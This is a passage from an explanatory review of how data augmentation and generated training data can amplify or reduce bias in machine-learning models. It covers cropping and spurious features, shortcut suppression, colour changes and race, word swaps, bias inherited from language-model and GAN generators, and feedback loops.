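The share of cows on grass is the same in all three training sets, so counting examples would not reveal the problem. A flexible network might do better than this simple model by using the ground only when it finds no animal. Even so, cropping makes the difference between grass and sand much more useful to learn, because the ground is the only cue in 60% of the crops.

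### Spider webs and polka dots

In *MODELDIFF*, Shah, Park and colleagues (2022) found that augmentation had strengthened some spurious features in real networks. They trained two sets of ResNet-18 classifiers on Living17, an animal-recognition task derived from ImageNet. For one set, they randomly mirrored and cropped the training images, using the default crop settings in PyTorch's image library. For the other, they left the images unaltered. All other settings were the same.

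The researchers looked for features without choosing them in advance. They trained many copies of each classifier on random subsets of the training images. For each test image, they then fitted a linear formula that predicts the classifier's output from which training images were in the subset. Its coefficients show how much each training image affects the output. The researchers removed the part of the coefficients that the two sets of classifiers share, leaving the training images that matter mainly with augmentation. Finally, they looked for groups of test images that depended on the same remaining training images.

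One of these groups consisted of spiders on webs, and another of salamanders with yellow spots. To test whether the classifiers used the webs and spots, the researchers laid a faint web or polka-dot pattern over other images. A web at 30% opacity raised average confidence in "spider" by 11 percentage points with augmentation and 1 point without. Polka dots raised confidence in "salamander" by 14 points with augmentation and 2 without. Stronger patterns widened the difference. Elsewhere the paper gives 13 and 15 points for the web.

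This is bias amplification by the definition used here, measured by the rise in confidence. It doesn't show that augmentation made the classifiers worse at recognising spiders. Those trained with augmentation averaged 89% accuracy, against 81% for the others, and may well have been better even on spiders without webs. The search picks out the largest differences, so it doesn't show how many features augmentation strengthened.

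Shah and colleagues used mirroring and cropping together, but cropping is the more likely cause of the reliance on webs and spots. A web often fills more of a photograph than the spider does, so a crop can keep the web and lose the spider. A crop can also cut off a salamander's outline and leave a recognisable patch of spotted skin. Mirroring keeps both the animal and its outline. Relying on spots is an example of texture bias, which means recognising things by surface pattern more than by shape.

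Accuracy is a poor guide to such differences. Hermann and colleagues (2020), cited by Shah and colleagues, found that ImageNet models within one percentage point of each other in accuracy varied significantly in how much they relied on shape. Learning rate and batch size can also affect which features a model relies on. In a separate experiment by Shah and colleagues, adding a small pattern of rectangles raised confidence in "truck" by 7 points in models trained with a low learning rate and large batches, but by 2 points in models trained with a high rate and small batches. A team that changes its augmentation and its learning rate together can't tell which of them changed the features its model relies on.

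### When augmentation weakens the spurious feature

In *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*, Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022) found that augmentation can also make a spurious feature harder to learn. Part of their argument is that augmentation can help a network learn genuine features that are rare. If most cows in a training set face right, a network may learn to recognise right-facing cows and memorise the few that face left, using irrelevant details of each picture. Mirroring the pictures makes the two views equally common, so the network learns both.

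They analyse this as a race between learning and memorising in a small two-layer network. A view that appears in a share ρ of the examples takes time proportional to 1/ρ to learn. Memorising an example by its noise takes time proportional to n/σ^q, where n is the number of training examples, σ is the strength of the noise and q is a constant of at least 3 that depends on the network. The network therefore learns a view only if ρ is larger than about σ^q/n. Once it fits all its examples, whether by learning views or memorising noise, further training changes it little.

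If n is 1,000 and σ^q is 100, the cutoff is 10%, ignoring constants. If left-facing cows made up 5% of the pictures, the network would memorise them. Mirroring raises their share to 50% and, by doubling n, lowers the cutoff to 5%. Shen and colleagues prove that without augmentation, the error on new data is at least about half the share of examples with rare views. With augmentation that makes all views equally common, the error is close to zero. The proof covers only a very simplified kind of data and a particular stopping time.

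For spurious features, the researchers give a proof sketch and an experiment. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs in 32 × 32 pixel pictures, after adding a row of random pixels to some of the images, always in the upper half for cats and the lower half for dogs. The baseline network saw only the central 28 × 28 pixels. A second network saw random crops of that size, which moved the row up or down slightly. For a third, the researchers shifted only the row, by up to two pixels.

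Both kinds of shifting improved accuracy on test images that had no added row, even when the rows for cats and dogs were far enough apart that their positions never overlapped. In that case, the row was as informative as before, but it was harder to learn because the network had to recognise it in five positions instead of one. Random crops sometimes helped more than shifting the row alone, perhaps because they also moved useful features such as ears.

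Cropping had opposite effects in the two studies, and crop size probably explains much of the difference. A 28 × 28 crop keeps 77% of a 32 × 32 image, so it rarely removes the cat. The default crops used by Shah and colleagues can keep as little as 8% of the image. Augmentation can make both the genuine and the spurious feature less reliable or harder to learn, and the model shifts towards whichever feature is affected less.

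To apply this condition, someone has to say which feature is genuine. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) explains that this depends on the task. In photographs of land birds and water birds, the background is spurious if the task is to classify birds by their bodies, but relevant if the task is to classify them by habitat. The training data may be identical for both tasks, so it cannot show which feature is genuine.

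Bias-weighted augmentation, the rule in *Data-Driven Analysis of Intersectional Bias in Image Classification*, transforms rare classes more strongly without taking this condition into account. Each class gets the weight N/(nC), where N is the number of training images, n the number in that class and C the number of classes. A weight of 1.2 means rotating images by up to 36° instead of 30° and covering more of each image with patches. The paper reports that accuracy on tables photographed in poor light against cluttered backgrounds rose from 60.4% to 84.7%, and that the estimated contribution of lighting and background to predictions for rare combinations of object and setting fell from 42% to 18%.

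These results are weak evidence for the weighting. Dark, cluttered tables make up about 1.2% of the data, or about 13 of the 1,050 test images, so the gain is roughly three images. Each method had only two training runs. The comparison model also had milder augmentation throughout, with rotations of up to 15°, so stronger augmentation for every class might have worked as well. The weights are also in doubt. Chairs had more images than the average class, so the formula gives them a weight of 0.96, but the paper reports 1.19.

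### Suppressing one shortcut at a time

Real datasets usually contain several spurious features, or shortcuts, and a transformation may weaken only one of them. Li and colleagues (2023) reported that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another, which they named the Whac-A-Mole effect. Their benchmark, UrbanCars, has two shortcuts, the background and an object that appears with the car. *MiMu* (2025), a paper on reducing shortcuts in transformer networks, still listed how shortcuts interact as an open question.

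*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) offers a theory of the effect, which the odds from the cow example can illustrate. Suppose a classifier distinguishes city cars from country cars. The car itself points to the right label in 90% of training pictures (odds of 9), the background in 95% (odds of 19) and a nearby object in 80% (odds of 4). To suppress a shortcut, the team replaces it at random in every training picture, so it no longer predicts the label. The table gives the odds of the right answer when the car itself is clear. The model is correct if these odds are above 1.

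| Test picture | No augmentation | Random objects | Random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both shortcuts fit the label | 684 | 171 | 36 |
| Only the background misleads | 1.9 | 0.47 | 36 |
| Only the object misleads | 43 | 171 | 2.3 |
| Both shortcuts mislead | 0.12 | 0.47 | 2.3 |

Randomising the objects makes the model fail on pictures in which only the background misleads. Before, the car and the object together outweighed the background in these pictures. In Alavi's theory, randomising the objects removes the object's contribution but leaves the weight on the background relative to the car unchanged. Misleading backgrounds therefore reduce accuracy more, which someone could mistake for greater reliance on the background. Real networks may also come to rely more on the background, but the larger drop in accuracy does not prove it.

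Alavi proves that in this simplified setting, suppressing more shortcuts never lowers accuracy in the worst-off group, although it can harm other groups. A team doesn't need to suppress every shortcut, because the model gets every group right once the genuine feature outweighs the remaining shortcuts combined. The team should therefore start with the strongest shortcut. In the example, randomising the backgrounds alone is enough.

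In simulations with data of the same simple kind, 98.4% of the losses the theory predicted occurred. Deep networks also showed the predicted pattern on pictures of cats and dogs with artificial shortcuts and on altered photographs of birds. The theory assumes edits to every training picture. When Alavi edited only half of them in the simulations, the suppressed shortcuts kept some weight and only 35% of the predicted losses occurred.

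### Colour, contrast and race

Transforming a picture of a person can alter a protected attribute. For example, changing the colours can make a face look like that of someone of another race. An, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization*, excluded colour changes for this reason when they trained a classifier to recognise whether a face was male or female.

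In one study, researchers trained a model on labelled faces from UTKFace and unlabelled faces from FairFace, two collections that record race. When the model was confident about an unlabelled face, they trained it to give the same answer for a transformed version. Their theory assumes that a transformed face stays in its racial group. They also balanced this training across groups defined by race and predicted sex, giving more weight to groups with fewer confident predictions. A colour change that moved a face into a different group would undermine both the theory and the balancing.

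The exclusion was incomplete because the remaining transformations included brightness changes and automatic contrast, which can lighten or darken skin. An and colleagues also did not measure how much the exclusion helped, since they compared their chosen set only with a weaker one of crops and flips.

Here are their results on the FairFace test images. All five versions use the same method for making the model fair on the labelled faces. The racial gap is the difference in accuracy between the two racial groups, in percentage points, calculated separately for men and women and then averaged. The last column is the variance in accuracy across the four combinations of sex and race, on the paper's own scale.

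| Training on transformed faces | Transformations | Accuracy | Racial gap | Variance across groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 74.4% | 9.8 | 6.9 |
| Unbalanced | Crops and flips | 77.1% | 6.6 | 12.2 |
| Unbalanced | Wider set | 83.9% | 9.3 | 8.2 |
| Balanced by group | Crops and flips | 77.3% | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Balanced by group | Wider set | 85.5% | 5.7 | 2.8 |

Without balancing, the wider set of transformations greatly improved accuracy but hardly changed the racial gap. Crops and flips narrowed the racial gap but raised the variance, which also reflects differences between men and women, though the figure of 12.2 varied a lot between runs. Balancing improved both the racial gap and the variance. Accuracy barely changed with crops and flips, and rose slightly with the wider set. The first row does not isolate the effect of augmentation, because that model had no access to the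 unlabelled faces.

Outside this method, changing a face's apparent race isn't always wrong. Darkening the skin in a photo doesn't change whether the face is male or female, so adding altered copies could teach a gender classifier to ignore skin colour, provided that the copies look like real people. In skin disease classification, however, colour is evidence. Redness is usually easier to see on light skin, so random colour changes might narrow the performance gap between light-skinned and dark-skinned patients merely by making the classifier worse for light-skinned patients. Tan and colleagues' encouraging results for combined augmentations do not show the effect of colour changes alone.

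### Adding an artefact on purpose

A team that knows which spurious feature a model relies on can target that feature with augmentation. In *Targeted Data Augmentation for Improving Model Robustness*, Mikołajczyk-Bareła, Ferlin and Grochowski (2025) insert the feature into training images at random, regardless of class. They found inserting the feature easier than removing it, which often leaves traces.

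Their main example is the dark frame that some cameras leave around a photograph of a skin lesion. In about 4,000 images with labelled artefacts, 2,000 of which they labelled by hand, 26% of malignant lesions had a frame, compared with 5% of benign ones. To measure how much frames affected predictions, they added them to all the test images and counted how many predictions changed. A vision transformer's predictions changed for 67% of the images, almost always from benign to malignant.

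Suppose a team adds frames to a random half of its training images. Frames then appear on 63% of malignant lesions and 53% of benign ones, and the odds ratio between frames and malignancy falls from 6.4 to 1.5. Adding a frame to every image would remove the remaining association, but the model would then have no unframed images to train on.

The next table compares training without added artefacts to training in which each image had a 50% chance of having one added. The F1 score, which combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) and recall, was measured on test images without added artefacts.

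| Artefact and model | Changed predictions, before | Changed predictions, after | F1 score, before | F1 score, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames, DenseNet | 25.6% | 0.7% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Frames, EfficientNet | 6.7% | 4.1% | 86.6% | 79.1% |
| Frames, vision transformer | 66.6% | 2.1% | 88.9% | 90.2% |
| Rulers, DenseNet | 1.9% | 1.2% | 89.6% | 88.9% |
| Rulers, EfficientNet | 2.3% | 2.1% | 87.9% | 89.0% |
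| Rulers, vision transformer | 2.5% | 0.5% | 88.9% | 80.3% |

The method greatly reduced the effect of frames on two of the three models. It also worked, with almost no loss of accuracy, for glasses in a collection of faces where men wore them almost eight times as often as women. But EfficientNet's F1 score fell by 13.5 points when every training image had an added frame, which doesn't fit the abstract's description of the increase in errors as "negligible". The tables don't show how much results vary between training runs, so some of these losses may be due to chance.

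Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues used different frames for training and testing, but they pasted both onto the images. A model might learn to ignore pasted frames and still treat a real one as a sign of cancer. Comparing its errors on lesions with and without real frames would show whether this happens. The tables also give no results by skin tone, age or sex, so they don't show whether removing the artefact helped some patients more than others.

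A person has to identify the artefact, judge that it is irrelevant, and decide what it should look like, where it may appear and how often to add it. For the faces, the researchers prepared 30 pairs of glasses for training and placed them at eye level. Counting artefacts helps with the first step but can mislead. Rulers appeared on 29% of the malignant lesions and 21% of the benign ones in the labelled images, which suggests that a ruler should make a model more likely to predict "malignant". Yet when the researchers added rulers to the test images, most of the predictions that changed went from malignant to benign. The labelled images may differ from the training data, as earlier research had linked rulers with benign lesions.

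### Swapping words in text

Counterfactual data augmentation applies a similar idea to text. For each sentence, a program adds a copy with the gendered words or names swapped. If 90 of 100 sentences about nurses use "she" and ten use "he", adding the swapped copies gives 100 of each, and the pronoun no longer predicts the occupation. In *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation*, an earlier version of their paper, Mikołajczyk-Bareła, Ferlin and Grochowski (2023) suggest swapping pronouns, and names that indicate ethnicity, but they did not test either.

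The swap needs a list of word pairs, but a simple list soon fails on sentences like "Anna said her husband drove her to the maternity ward", from a set of medical notes labelled by whether the patient is pregnant.

| Rule | Result | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Replace "her" with "his" and "husband" with "wife" | "Anna said his wife drove his to the maternity ward." | The second "his" is ungrammatical |
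| Use "him" where "her" is an object | "Anna said his wife drove him to the maternity ward." | The name still suggests a woman, so "his" seems to refer to someone else |
| Also replace "Anna" with "Daniel" | "Daniel said his wife drove him to the maternity ward." | The label "pregnant" is probably wrong |

A program that analyses grammar can fix the first problem, and a list of paired names can fix the second, although names also carry information about age and ethnicity, so the choice of pairs matters. Whether the third is a problem depends on the task. The final sentence is a good example for a model that detects complaints about hospitals, because the patient's sex doesn't affect whether a sentence is a complaint. For a model that detects pregnancy, someone has to exclude such sentences or change their labels.

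Even a flawless swap breaks only the listed associations. Changing "she" to "he" in a CV leaves other signs of the applicant's sex, such as a women's sport or the career breaks in the hiring example, and does not correct any unfair rating.

Alavi's theory roughly estimates how many faulty edits a model can tolerate. In the car example, suppose the team has randomised the backgrounds but not the objects, and its edits accidentally change the car to the other type, without changing the label, in 12.5% of the training pictures. The car then points to the right label in only 0.9 × 87.5% + 0.1 × 12.5% = 80% of them. This makes it no more reliable than the object, and the model starts to fail on pictures where the object points to the wrong label. If the team has randomised the objects too, the limit on faulty edits rises to 50%.

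The tolerance for faulty edits can be far smaller when the training data contain no exceptions to the remaining shortcuts and the model trains until it fits every example. In one of Alavi's simulations, a single faulty edit among 1,000 examples reduced accuracy in the worst group to zero. Penalising large coefficients restored some tolerance.

On standard benchmarks, Alavi's method also did better with exact edits than with edits made by generative models. With a library of exact edits for each dataset, it beat methods that use group labels on both UrbanCars and Waterbirds, a set of bird images with misleading backgrounds. With generated edits, it still beat ordinary training on five of six benchmarks.

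## Generated data and the biases of the generator

Generative models can supply examples that a team couldn't make by copying or editing the ones it has. With ten photographs of Middle Eastern faces, a team can ask an image model for ninety more, each of a different person. This variety comes from what the model has learned. Copying can only multiply biases already in the team's data, but a generator may also add its own, either through errors in learning or from training data that the team has never seen.

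A perfect generator would reproduce every association in its training data, including the unfair ones. In the Adult data, men are about three times as likely as women to be high earners, and a perfect generator's records would show the same disparity. An imperfect generator can narrow or widen it. To reduce a bias reliably, someone has to specify a goal other than faithful reproduction.

### Generators that neglect rare groups

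In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the generator learns only from the feedback of the discriminator, the network that judges its output. If a group makes up 1% of the real images and the discriminator trains on 64 of them at a time, about half of these batches contain nobody from the group. A generator that never produces images of the group therefore gets little correction. This failure to generate some kinds of real images is called mode collapse.

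Jain, Olmo and colleagues (2020), in *Imperfect ImaGANation*, trained GANs on 17,245 photographs of engineering professors at US universities. Crowd workers classified samples of the real and generated faces by majority vote. Faces with mostly feminine features made up 20% of the real photographs but only 6.7% of the output of DCGAN, a GAN that was popular because it needed little computing power. The share of non-white faces fell from 24% to 1.3%. ProGAN, a more advanced model, did not show a similar drop in feminine faces, but only 11.3% of its faces were non-white.

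These shares come from small samples, apparently 50 real faces and 150 from each generator. Chance is very unlikely to explain DCGAN's losses, but the size of ProGAN's losses is uncertain.

If a team doubled its dataset with DCGAN's faces, the non-white share would fall from 24% to about 13%. The few non-white faces added might also be of little use. The crowd workers agreed less often about DCGAN's feminine and non-white faces than about the others, which suggests that those images were worse. ProGAN also produced lower-quality images of non-white faces.

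Starting from a picture of someone in the rare group did not prevent bias. Jain and colleagues trained CycleGAN, which converts images from one collection to the style of another, to make photos of celebrities look like photos of engineering professors. It added glasses and smiles, but it also lightened the skin of non-white celebrities and gave women more masculine features. These examples were illustrative, so they don't show how often these changes occurred.

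### Inheriting bias from a language model

With a pretrained language model, much of the bias may come from data that the team did not collect. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, use "bias inheritance" for the spread and amplification of such biases through generated training text. They vary the bias ratio,

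γ = |D_a| / |D|,

where D_a is the generated data and D is the whole training set.

In the main experiment on gender, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote biographies of architects, dentists, nurses, painters, professors and software engineers. The researchers then fine-tuned the same model to identify a person's profession from a biography. The training set always had 3,600 biographies, and the generated share, γ, was 0, 5, 10, 20 or 50%. A higher γ therefore meant fewer real biographies, with 1,800 left at 50%. Half of the real biographies were of men and half were of women.

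The researchers used six types of prompt to bring out different biases. "Contextual" prompts describe one person, and "contrastive" prompts ask for a biography of the more outstanding of two colleagues. "Explicit" prompts state characteristics such as sex, and "implicit" prompts give only a name. A name suggests both sex and culture, so only the explicit prompts have separate versions for single and combined characteristics.

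| Type of bias | How the prompt describes people |
|---|---|
| Contextual, single, explicit | One person, by sex |
| Contextual, intersectional, explicit | One person, by age, sex and culture |
| Contextual, implicit | One person, by name |
| Contrastive, single, explicit | Two colleagues, by sex |
| Contrastive, intersectional, explicit | Two colleagues, by age, sex and culture |
| Contrastive, implicit | Two colleagues, by name |

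A seventh, neutral prompt gave only the profession.

On 1,800 real test biographies, half of them of women, generated text raised accuracy for men and lowered it for women with every type of prompt and at every ratio. Li and colleagues plot the changes instead of tabulating them, but their significance tests make chance an unlikely explanation. The loss of real biographies is also unlikely to explain the difference by itself, since the training set lost as many biographies of men as of women. The researchers suspect that men dominate Llama's original training text.

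The contrastive explicit and contextual implicit prompts did the most harm. A direct comparison between a man and a woman may exaggerate the differences between them. The contextual implicit prompt, as listed in the paper, gives a name but no profession. If the researchers used it in that form, many biographies would not have matched their profession labels, which could explain part of the harm.

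Li and colleagues also asked the fine-tuned models to recommend salaries for real people based on their biographies. Generated training text raised the recommendations for both sexes, but more for men with every type of prompt except contrastive implicit. In a hiring test, the models chose among eight names, one man and one woman from each of four cultures. Selection rates rose more for Spanish men than for Spanish women, and almost always fell for Arabic candidates of both sexes. A team that compared only men with women would have missed the drop for Arabic candidates.

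In parallel experiments on cultural bias, generated text at ratios of 10% and 20% generally improved the detection of spam, vulgar language and hate speech. But performance fell on tasks more directly concerned with prejudice, such as detecting misogyny and homophobia, and it fell further as the ratio rose.

The researchers then repeated the gender experiment over several rounds, each time mixing newly sampled real biographies with an equal amount of text from the neutral prompt. Recommended salaries rose for men and fell for women, widening the pay gap with each round. Accuracy at identifying professions eventually fell for both sexes, despite an early gain for men.

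### When the effect runs the other way

A larger experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini gave the opposite result. Li and colleagues started with 89,600 real biographies, 6,400 for each sex in each of seven professions, and replaced half with generated ones. Recommended salaries rose for women and fell for men, and the model chose women more often in the hiring test.

Li and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's efforts to make the model fair and inclusive made it favour women, and that training on its own text strengthened this. They did not test this explanation, and both the model and the amount of data differed from the Llama experiment. However, a smaller experiment shows that a reversal doesn't require a large dataset. With the same setup as for Llama and half the text generated, four Qwen3 models from Alibaba shifted towards men, while a DeepSeek model shifted towards women. Among the Qwen3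 models, the pay gap generally widened with model size.

A shift towards women reduces bias if men were overrepresented, but amplifies it if women already were. These models are well behind those of late 2026, and because their results conflict, they give no basis for predicting which way a current model would shift. A team has to measure the effect of the generator it uses.

### More biographies of women, worse results for women

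When the prompt gave only the profession, Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men in five of the six professions, including software engineering but not architecture. Li and colleagues suggest that this imbalance contributed to the wider gap between the sexes. But if the number of biographies were what mattered, the imbalance should have helped women.

The additional biographies may have made the women's data less realistic than the men's. Suppose that at a ratio of 50%, the training set has 300 real biographies of software engineers, including 150 of women, and 300 generated ones, including 200 of women.

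| | Real | Generated | Total | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 150 | 200 | 350 | 43% |
| Men | 150 | 100 | 250 | 60% |

Women are now the majority, but most of what the model learns about them comes from text Llama generated. If the female engineers in that text mostly mentor students and win awards for teamwork, the model may fail to recognise a real female engineer whose biography is about compilers.

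This explanation is untested. Li and colleagues found that generated and real texts usually differed in the model's internal representations, but they did not compare the size of the difference for men and women. There is some evidence that the number of biographies of women was not the main cause, because accuracy for women also fell when the prompts specified each person's sex, which let the researchers rather than Llama set that number.

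The generator's biases limit what balancing by group and class can achieve. Adding generated examples for a particular combination of group and class changes the proportions as intended, but the examples may misrepresent the group, which counting them cannot reveal.

### Three attempts at repair

Li and colleagues tried three ways of reducing bias inheritance during fine-tuning. One was to put a sentence before each generated text warning that it might be biased. Another was to mask words that identify a group, replacing names with a placeholder and "he" or "she" with "they". The third added a penalty to the training objective:

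L_align = (E_real[φ(x, y)] − E_generated[φ(x, y)])².

Here φ turns a question x and its answer y into a list of numbers that represents their meaning, and E is the average over the real or the generated data. The penalty is large when the two averages are far apart.

| Method | Where it helped most | Where it did little or failed |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Identifying professions, recommending salaries | Hiring at ratios above 5%, subtle cultural questions |
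| Masking | Explicit comparisons between groups, low ratios | Salaries at high ratios, implicit biases |
| Alignment penalty | Recommending salaries, hiring at ratios up to 20% | Some types of bias at 50%, cultural data in which real and generated texts were already similar |

No method worked in every case, because each depends on a condition that often isn't met. A warning helps only if the model can recognise the bias, and for one type of contrastive prompt it may have drawn more attention to the differences between groups. Masking, like swapping pronouns, leaves other signs of a person's sex, and masking can remove context that the model needs.

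The alignment penalty compares only averages. Suppose Llama makes women sound warmer than they do in real biographies and makes men sound colder by the same amount. If there are equal numbers of women and men, the errors cancel and the penalty is zero. Computing the penalty separately for women and men would detect both errors, but that requires group labels.

For GPT-4o-mini, the aim was to undo the shift against men. Masking raised men's recommended salaries and their share of hiring recommendations, but a gap between the sexes remained. Li and colleagues conclude that repairs during fine-tuning are not enough for subtle biases in open-ended tasks, and that a team also has to design the generation process carefully.

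### Two rounds of training on a model's labels

A model's output can end up in its successors' training data, even if nobody intends it. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, call the resulting changes model-induced distribution shifts and warn that training on synthetic data amplifies bias.

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) illustrates the mechanism with photographs of women in health care. Two-thirds of the women are nurses and one-third are doctors, but nothing in the photographs shows which. A model trained to minimize errors therefore labels every woman a nurse. Suppose the original dataset has 200 photographs labelled "nurse" and 100 labelled "doctor". If the model labels 300 more, the dataset has 500 labelled "nurse" and still only 100 labelled "doctor". Another 300 bring the "nurse" count to 800, while the "doctor" count stays at 100.

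| How new photographs get labels | Nurses at the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model gives the likeliest label | 67% | 83% | 89% |
| People label half, model gives the rest the likeliest label | 67% | 75% | 78% |
| Model picks labels at random in the proportions it has learned | 67% | 67% | 67% |

The last method, sampling, keeps the share of nurses stable apart from chance variation, but it mislabels more individual women. Random labels in these proportions are right for only 56% of the photographs. Always giving the most likely label has the lowest error rate, being right for 67%, but it does not keep the share stable.

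### When the loop stays stable

Taori and Hashimoto prove a limit on how far such a loop can drift. In each round, people label m new examples and the latest model labels k. Suppose that the bias in a model's output never differs from the bias in its training data by more than δ. Then, however many rounds there are, the output differs from the original human-labelled data by at most

((m + k) / m) × δ.

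If people label one example in five, the multiplier is 5, so an error of 2 percentage points per round can grow to 10 points at most. At that limit, the training data are 8 points off and the model adds 2, so its output is 10 points off. That output makes up four-fifths of the next batch and the rest is correct, so the batch is again 8 points off on average and the error stops growing.

The guarantee has three conditions. People must keep supplying a share of the new labels, since the limit disappears when m is zero. The model's own error must be small and must not grow as the dataset does. The inputs must also keep the same distribution, so the model may label new photographs but not affect which ones arrive. Generative augmentation often breaks the last condition because it creates the inputs too. If DCGAN cut the share of feminine faces by two-thirds each time it trained on its own output,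 the share would fall from 20% to 6.7% and then to 2.2%.

In experiments, the initial error mattered a great deal. Taori and Hashimoto trained image classifiers on data in which half the pictures were of dogs. After 90 rounds in which the model labelled 80% of the new images, the share of "dog" predictions had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. The model's errors tended to follow the proportions in its training data, much as if it had sampled its labels from that data.

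The result was very different for activities such as cooking, where about 70% of the labelled images showed women. The initial model predicted a woman 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, this rose to 97% when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and to 95% when it supplied half. Most of the amplification therefore happened before any feedback. Predictions for activities associated with men became more male at the same time, so an average over all activities could have hidden both changes.

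When a language model trains on its own text, the way it chooses words affects how that text changes. Taori and Hashimoto repeatedly trained GPT-2, an early language model, on data that included its own sentence completions, and used the number of quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. With a method close to sampling, the average rose from 0.4 to 0.6 per completion over 13 rounds. With beam search, which looks for the most probable text, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7. Beam search also made the completions less toxic, so feedback can increase one property of the text while reducing another.

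Stability preserves any existing bias. *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*, a 2024 paper on people who adapt their behaviour to an automated decision, includes a theorem about a decision-maker with a systematic bias towards one group. If the model labels new examples by sampling, the other group stays disadvantaged and the unfairness does not change in the long run.

### Five rounds of generated biographies

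In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested a loop in which generated text replaced the previous training text. They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, on 27,752 real biographies from 28 professions. The model then wrote a new set for the next round of training. It either completed biographies from their real openings, so that about half of each text was generated, or saw three real biographies and wrote a new one. In each round, the researchers either kept training the same model or restarted from an earlier version.

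Each model was tested on real biographies. The gap below is the difference, in percentage points, between how often the model correctly identified men's and women's professions. It combines the differences across professions, giving larger ones more weight. All versions started with a gap of 13.2 points.

| Training text after the start | Model in each round | Highest later gap | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|
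| Real biographies | Same model | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| Completed from real openings | Same model | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Completed from real openings | Restarted | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Written from three examples | Same model | 18.8 | 13.5 |
| Written from three examples | Restarted | 19.7 | 18.9 |

The first row shows that extra training alone did not widen the gap. With completed biographies and the same model throughout, the disadvantage for male nurses grew from 9 points to 43, and for female professors from 22 to 31. The gap narrowed for some other professions, including interior designers.

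Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias grows before a model's general ability declines, and that restarting the model slows the process. The first round supports the first claim. With completed biographies and the same model, the gap rose to 15.8 while the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, barely moved from 42.1%. The score later dropped to 32.1%, but it also dropped to 34.6% with real biographies, so repeated training caused much of the decline.

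The evidence for restarting is mixed. Restarting reduced the final gap with completed biographies but raised it with biographies written from examples. The low final gap of 13.5 is not a recovery, because by then the model's MMLU score was near chance and its accuracy at identifying professions had fallen from 80% to 72%. Each round has only one reported value and no error bars, so small differences between versions are unreliable.

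These loops don't contradict the stability theorem, because they didn't meet two of its conditions. No newly collected human biographies entered the training data between rounds, and the model generated the biographies itself.

### More records, the same disparity

A generator trained on biased tables can reproduce them well. *Data Augmentation via Diffusion Model to Enhance AI Fairness* (Blow, Qian and colleagues, 2024) trained a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic records step by step, on the Adult data. It added up to 150,000 synthetic rows to a training set of 28,048. The synthetic rows closely matched the real distributions of sex, race, education and occupation.

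The researchers also tried Reweighing, which weights the rows by group and class. The table shows the statistical parity difference by race.

| Model | Original data | With 150,000 synthetic rows | Original data, reweighted | With synthetic rows, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | −0.24 | −0.22 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Random forest | −0.20 | −0.19 | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| Naive Bayes | −0.30 | −0.42 | −0.11 | −0.09 |

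Synthetic rows alone hardly changed the disparity in two of the models and increased it in the third. Reweighting produced most of the reduction in disparity, even without any synthetic rows.

The synthetic rows may have helped a little after reweighting. In logistic regression, reweighting the original data overcorrected equal opportunity, leaving an 11-point difference in favour of the disadvantaged group, and adding synthetic rows reduced this to 3 points. But the benefit did not grow steadily with the number of synthetic rows. With 100,000 of them, the reweighted logistic regression had a statistical parity difference of −0.10, twice as large as without any.

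### Asking for the missing examples

A team can also build the correction into the generator. *Beyond Privacy* (2023), a paper on the uses of synthetic data, explains that a generator with suitable constraints can produce fair data from unfair data. Someone must first choose a definition of fairness, because the constraint enforces only that definition.

A simpler approach is to request particular groups, which produced the most encouraging results in medical imaging. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, the researchers set the mix of sexes and ages, and the generated images nearly doubled the worst group's score. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* used generated images to counter a correlation between disease and sex. In both cases, people used group information to decide what the generator should make.

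*Chameleon* (Erfanian, Jagadish and Asudeh, 2024) automates much of this process for photographs. The system finds groups with fewer images than a chosen minimum and works out a small set of additions that would fill the gaps. It then gives an image generator a real photograph from the dataset, with the person masked out, and a description of the person to put there. Using this photograph keeps the background and framing similar to the rest of the data. The system rejects generated images that look too different from the dataset or that human raters find unrealistic.

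The researchers tested it on 756 portraits, of which 40 showed Black people, 19 Hispanic people and 10 Middle Eastern people. They set a minimum of 100 portraits per group. The image generator DALL·E 2 produced 307 images for $4.91, and 231 passed both checks, exactly the number needed to bring all three groups up to 100. They then trained a classifier to recognise a person's recorded race and tested it only on real photographs.

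| Group | Precision, before | Precision, after | Recall, before | Recall, after | F1 score, before | F1 score, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| Hispanic | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Middle Eastern | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Everyone | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Adding examples of a rare class can raise its recall merely by making the model predict that class more often, as SMOTE does, but this usually lowers precision. Here recall and precision both rose for all three groups, which suggests that the classifier learned something useful from the generated faces. However, overall precision fell, and four out of five faces that the classifier labelled Middle Eastern still belonged to other groups.

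With so few real photographs of these groups, the exact gains are uncertain. Erfanian and colleagues also compared the enlarged dataset only with the original, so the results don't show how much of the gain would have come from copying the 69 real photographs.

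## How much group information is needed

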